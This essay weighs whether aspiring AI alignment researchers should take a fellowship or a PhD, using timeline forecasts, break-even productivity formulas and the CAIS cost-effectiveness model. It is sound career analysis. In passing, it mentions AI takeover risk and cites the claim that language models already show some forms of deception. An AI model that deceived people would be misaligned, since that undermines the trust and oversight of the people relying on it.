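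A paper finished before transformative AI arrives may still be too late, because AI developers need time to use the result. If they needed six months, a fellow's nine-month lag would effectively become 15 months. With a median forecast of three years until transformative AI, the chance of being in time would fall from 84% to 75%.

Someone who can't decide between two forecasts should average the chances they imply instead of their medians. Suppose a student thinks medians of three and 21 years are equally plausible. The chance of completing a six-year PhD before transformative AI arrives is 25% under the first forecast and 82% under the second, which averages to about 54%. Averaging the medians first gives 12 years and a chance of 71%, which is much too high.

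### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that arrival is as likely in the first year as in any later one. If arrival were instead certain to come between years four and six, with every date in that period equally likely, the median would be five years, but the formula would give the wrong answer for all three lags.

| Lag | Formula with a five-year median | True chance of finishing first |
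|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 90% | 100% |
| Two years | 76% | 100% |
| Six years | 44% | 0% |

If transformative AI is more than three but less than six years away, cutting a newcomer's lag from six years to three would let them produce useful alignment research before it arrives. A newcomer with a two-year lag would already be in time, so cutting that lag to nine months wouldn't change whether they are.

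No current forecaster is that certain, but published forecasts do spread their probability differently from the formula. In August, Halstead forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecast gave a 60% chance of arrival by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the yearly chance were constant, as the formula assumes, 60% by the first date would imply about 90% by the second. Halstead's forecast thus leaves a 20% chance of arrival after January 2035, twice the formula's 10%. That is reasonable, because if AI still can't replace software engineers in 2030, the problem is probably harder than forecasters thought. Under a forecast like this, people on slow routes have a better chance than the formula suggests.

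The panel's forecast also favours slow routes, because its experts think AGI is unlikely to arrive early. They put a quarter of the chance of its arrival before 2039, whereas the formula, using their median of 2050, would put that quarter before 2036. If the experts' quarter is spread evenly over the 13 years to 2039, and AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, the chance of finishing a six-year PhD before AGI is about 91%, compared with 84% under the formula.

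Forecasters also change their minds while people are training. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August, he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029, and in November he expected one in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025. A student who chose a route because of either forecaster's latest median could have had reason to change plans twice in two years.

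The models behind these dates can be very sensitive to one assumption. METR pointed out that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each further doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete gets easier. By August, the model also used revenue and the speed-up AI gives to programmers, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo still had to revise the forecast three months later.

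Mowshowitz advises against planning around one date. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This gives newcomers a reason to choose routes that produce something useful early and still leave them better trained if transformative AI takes longer.

The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, though governments or companies could slow it down. Kokotajlo told the Senate that Altman, Amodei and Musk all support controlling the speed of the most advanced AI development, but have done little about it so far. If the median time to transformative AI is one year without a slowdown, there is a 2% chance of finishing a six-year PhD before it arrives. Adding a 20% chance of a pause long enough for everyone now in training to finish raises that to 21%.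 For a fellow who needs nine months, the chance rises from 59% to 68%.

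## When a slower training is worth the delay

Slower training lowers the chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, but it may produce a better researcher. Someone choosing between a fellowship and a PhD therefore needs to know how much more the PhD would have to improve their research to justify the extra years.

### The break-even condition

Suppose two people decide today to work on alignment. One takes a fellowship and starts useful research after nine months. The other does an American PhD and starts after six years, 5.25 years later than the first. Assume for now that the student produces nothing useful during the PhD, that each person works at a constant rate once trained, and that research stops mattering when transformative AI arrives.

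If AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, with a median of *m* years, then anyone who finishes training before it arrives can expect *m*/ln 2, or about 1.44*m*, useful years afterwards, however long they trained. With a median of three years, that is 4.33 years. The fellow has an 84% chance of finishing in time and the student a 25% chance, so the fellow can expect 3.64 years of useful research and the student 1.08. The student would need to be 3.4 times as productive as the fellow to break even.

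In general, a route that takes *D* years longer is worth the delay only if it makes the researcher at least 2^(*D*/*m*) times as productive. If the delay is as long as the median, *m*, the researcher must become at least twice as productive.

Useful work during the training lowers the required ratio, because the student has less to make up after graduating. If the student works at a fraction *f* of the fellow's rate throughout the delay, the ratio falls to *f* + (1 − *f*) × 2^(*D*/*m*). The table gives this ratio for the 5.25-year delay.

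| Median time to arrival | No useful work during the PhD | Half the fellow's rate during the PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38 | 19.5 |
| 3 years | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 21 years | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Ana, who worked on alignment throughout her PhD, would not get the whole reduction, because her first alignment paper took 21 months. With a three-year median, if she started useful work two years into her PhD at half the fellow's rate, she would need to be about 2.6 times as productive after graduating. Ben, who studied computer vision and published on alignment after more than seven years, would need to be 4.5 times as productive.

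The fellow also improves in the meantime. If the fellow's productivity doubles by the time the student graduates, then with a three-year median the student must be 4.4 times as productive as the fellow was at the start, or 2.2 times as productive as the fellow is by then. The 2.2 is lower than the 3.4 required if the fellow doesn't improve, because the student missed only the fellow's least productive years.

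The same condition determines when to stop training. Another year is worth it only if it raises productivity by more than 26% with a three-year median, 7% with a ten-year median, or 3% with a 21-year median. A beginner could easily improve by 26% in a year of good supervision, but someone in the fifth year of a PhD might not.

Two of the assumptions make the PhD look better than it should. People retire, so a late start is a bigger disadvantage when the median is long. If both people stop work 40 years from now, the bar with a 21-year median rises from 1.2 to 1.3. And if transformative AI were certain to arrive within six years, no increase in productivity after graduation could compensate for a six-year PhD.

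### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, built a more detailed model in 2023 to compare programmes that train researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures their benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community, at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

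CAIS adjusts for people who differ from this standard. It counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. The expected QARYs from one participant are

scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) d*t*

where *t* is the number of years since the programme began. The benefit of a programme is the difference between this total with the programme and without it.

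CAIS's simplest example is a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, who graduate in two years and retire 58 years later. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. CAIS assumes that those who do will work on adversarial robustness at full productivity until they retire, and it applies no time discount. Each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme, they would have worked on topics that CAIS considers of little relevance to safety, and it counts that work as zero. The programme therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

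The real programmes look much less valuable once CAIS accounts for lower productivity early in a career, people leaving AI, and the delay before research appears.

| Programme | QARYs before these adjustments | QARYs after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student group at a top university | 980 | 50 | about 20-fold |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 900 | 17 | about 50-fold |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 340 | 6.4 | about 50-fold |
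| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 3,100 | 43 | about 70-fold |

The student group loses least because some members are already PhD students and will do research soon, while the high-school students lose most because they start latest. Discounting alone can have an effect this large. If research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, as CAIS assumes, the value of the undergraduate's research in the simple example falls from 1.16 QARYs to about 0.06, even if they are fully productive and have no chance of leaving.

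CAIS calls the model's assumptions "first-pass guesses". Its staff mostly filled them in second-hand after brief thought, then adjusted them for consistency and to reflect disagreements with people outside CAIS. They didn't discuss the Atlas numbers with Atlas's main organisers, who were too busy. The reductions in the table are derived from those guesses rather than measured by following participants.

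Even as guesses, these figures show how much the value of a PhD depends on the alternative. CAIS estimates that a student halfway through a PhD is at about half of peak productivity, so the student's work counts for about 0.05 of a scientist's. After graduation, the average student from a top programme counts for about 0.67, because some become professors and others engineers. Someone who could get a scientist's job straight away (counting for 1) would lose by doing the PhD, whatever the forecast. For someone who would otherwise remain an engineer (counting for 0.1), the break-even condition makes the PhD worth a 5.25-year delay if the forecast's median is above about a year and a half.

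I wouldn't put much weight on that last result. It depends on counting one scientist as ten engineers and one professor as a hundred. Becoming a professor also usually takes several years after the PhD. And engineers can become research leads without a doctorate, which would raise the value of the faster route.

### The research discount rate

The research discount rate is the percentage by which a year of research loses value for each year it is delayed. At CAIS's rate of 20%, research done in eight years, about when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD, is worth 0.8^8 = 0.17 of research done now, so one year of research today is worth about six years of research then. Someone who thinks research instead becomes 20% more valuable with each year of waiting would trade a year of research today for just 0.23 of a year in eight years' time.

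A 20% annual discount has the same effect as the survival discount for a median arrival of about 3.1 years, since 2^(−1/3.1) is 0.8. CAIS bases the 20% rate mainly on how research fields grow, so the rate doesn't imply that CAIS expected transformative AI by 2026. New subjects in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers work on neglected problems and can influence the direction of the field. CAIS suggests that mechanistic interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. CAIS also finds a 30% rate plausible and mentions short timelines only as a further reason for a high rate.

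If the 20% is entirely due to neglect, the chance of arriving too late must be added to it. This more than triples the bar for a 5.25-year delay with no useful work during the training.

| Median time to arrival | Chance of arrival only | With a 20% discount for neglect as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.4 | 10.9 |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 21 years | 1.2 | 3.8 |

So a student who accepts CAIS's argument has a strong reason to start early even if the superforecasters are right about AGI. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, the bar with a three-year median falls from 3.4 to 1.3.

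The technical AI safety workforce grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, which partly supports the neglect argument. But growth in the number of researchers doesn't show that each one's work loses value at the same rate. A field with many juniors may need research leads more than a small field does, and today's shortage of supervisors suggests this has already happened. So I think 20% is more reasonable for a contributor's work than for a future supervisor's.

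### Whether short timelines rule out a PhD

Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes around five years. They consider the training much more attractive if transformative AI is ten years away, because about five years would remain for research. A reader objected that people often confuse "within ten years" with "in about ten years", and thought that many "within ten years" forecasts favour starting research as soon as possible. Under the constant-chance model with a ten-year median, transformative AI has a 29% chance of arriving during the five years of training.

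Another reader replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every world. A PhD that made someone's research three times as good could be worth doing even if it left them half as long to do that research. The threefold improvement was only an illustration, but the reader found it plausible because some researchers achieve far more than others. If a PhD does improve research that much, a delay of 5.25 years is worthwhile with any median above 3.3 years.

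The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument in *Broad timelines* (2026). Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the project keeps 80% of its value. Ord also lists a PhD among slow but potentially valuable projects. Because people's best option is often several times better than their next best, Ord guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to produce results will remain someone's best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

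The leading objection in the comments on Ord's essay was that work aimed at short timelines achieves more, because if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and the world will be much like today's and so easier to plan for. The commenter who raised it also gave a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. With a five-year median, the bar for a 5.25-year delay is about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for Ord's median of 12 years. The commenter added that work designed for short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, but that the reverse is less true.

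However, if AGI arrives soon, many newcomers could do little even by hurrying. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview with the organization that if AGI arrives in 2029, a student who has just started college might not graduate in time. He thought someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help ten or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore advised young people to prepare for AGI arriving somewhat later, and established people, who have less to gain from further training, to focus on it arriving soon.

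Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about who should aim for which scenario. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because society would have more time to deal with other dangers, such as extreme concentration of power. Focusing on 2027 would therefore make sense only for someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in that scenario. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers who can start work immediately, but considers outreach to students much less valuable if the 2027 date is right. It calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

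*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* proposes an exercise for newcomers who drop everything for projects that might pay off soon, often without the experience to contribute much. They write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk if its date were right. They then multiply each plan's impact by the likelihood of its date and choose the plan with the highest result.

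The exercise can lead someone to the wrong plan because it counts each plan's impact in only one scenario. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in two, seven or 16 years, and a PhD makes someone twice as productive as a fellow but allows no useful work before it ends. The table shows the results in years of a fellow's work.

| AI arrives in | Fellowship | PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 | 0 |
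| 7 years | 6.25 | 2 |
| 16 years | 15.25 | 20 |
| Average | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The PhD has the highest single number, 20, so someone following the exercise would choose it. But the fellowship is slightly better on average, because it also produces something in the other two cases. The averages are close enough that a little useful work during the PhD would make the PhD better on average.

A reader of the exercise thought people overestimate how long they need to become useful. The reader knew of a few people who had contributed within a year, most of them with backgrounds in machine learning. The MATS records suggest that contributing this quickly is fairly common, at least among people admitted to a selective programme.

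### Personal fit

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in early 2023 that calculations based on AGI timelines matter less than whether a particular PhD suits a particular person. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* uses a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website, with a median arrival date for AGI of July 2027. The forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would come more than six years later and a 9% chance that it already existed. Excluding that 9%, a career delayed by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay would be worth it if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact.

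Lawsen thought the right PhD could easily make that much difference. PhDs vary in how much direction the supervisor gives and how closely the research group works together, and only some careers require the degree. Lawsen also objected to treating a PhD as six years of lost time, since it is closer to an entry-level research job. Collin Burns, for example, produced a well-regarded alignment paper in the second year of a PhD.

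One reader replied that this didn't support the title, because if the forecast date moves closer, fewer people should do PhDs, and those who do should be an especially good fit. Lawsen answered that a change in the forecast makes little difference to the value of each option, while personal fit can make a very large difference.

The break-even condition supports Lawsen when median timelines are long and the reader when they are short. Shortening the median from 25 years to 20 raises the productivity multiple needed to justify a 5.25-year delay only from 1.16 to 1.20, and the choice of supervisor could easily matter more. Shortening it from ten years to three raises the multiple from 1.4 to 3.4. With a median of one year, the multiple is 38, and few people could be confident that even an excellent PhD would make them that much more productive. For someone who believes the AI Futures Project's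 latest forecast, the decision depends heavily on timelines, unless the PhD would let them start useful alignment research almost immediately.

### Whether later work is better informed

Another reader thought Lawsen had understated the urgency by treating all research before AGI as equally valuable. Some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. The reader also expected the safety community to keep growing by 10–20% a year or more, which would make early work on building it worth several times as much as the same work a decade later.

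Lawsen replied that people who work just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. A growing field of juniors also makes research leads more useful, and work done after AGI may still have some value. The reader accepted these as reasons for research to gain value over time.

Toby Ord set out both sides of this question in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Work done far in advance can be misguided because people don't yet know what they will face. But it is easier to set a field's direction while the field is small, and improvements in skill or in the number of researchers bring benefits for longer if they come early. By this reasoning, a PhD is partly a way to build skill early so that later research is better informed. That is a good reason to train now, but it doesn't show that the training should take six years.

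*“Endgame Safety” for AGI* lists several bad arguments for postponing safety research, including the claim that researchers close to AGI will obviously be in a much better position. CAIS also defends early work, noting that language models already show some forms of deception and that benchmarks can remain useful even if future AI has a different design. The Stanford retest, in which most findings about language models soon weakened or failed, is evidence for waiting. An alignment paper from the second year of a PhD could be out of date by graduation, though the student would keep the skills learned while writing it.

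### Leaving a PhD and entering one

Lawsen noted that it is easier to leave a PhD than to enter one, so a student whose AI timelines suddenly shorten can still leave. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late-2024 post aimed at junior safety researchers, argues that applying also leaves options open. An application takes a few days to a few weeks and costs about $80 in fees per programme, and an applicant who gets an offer doesn't have to decide until the course starts.

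This option reduces how much a student loses if the forecast is wrong. A student who leaves after two years to do safety research has lost about two years. With a three-year median, the student would need to be only 1.6 times as productive to make up for the lost time.

The option to leave has limits, though. Lawsen admitted that a student who learns that timelines are short because AGI has just arrived can't do anything useful with the news, whereas someone who acted on a short forecast can still do a PhD if AI turns out to be slow. Leaving is also hard in practice. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes students who ought to quit but don't, because they fear failing or letting people down. Before starting, its author had planned to review the PhD later and be prepared to leave, and found that this made the decision easier.

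A newcomer may not have to choose between the routes straight away. If MATS keeps to its summer 2026 schedule, someone could apply this month to both MATS and American PhD programmes, spend the summer on a fellowship, and decide in September whether to start the PhD. By then they would have nine more months of evidence about AI progress and a mentor who had seen their research.
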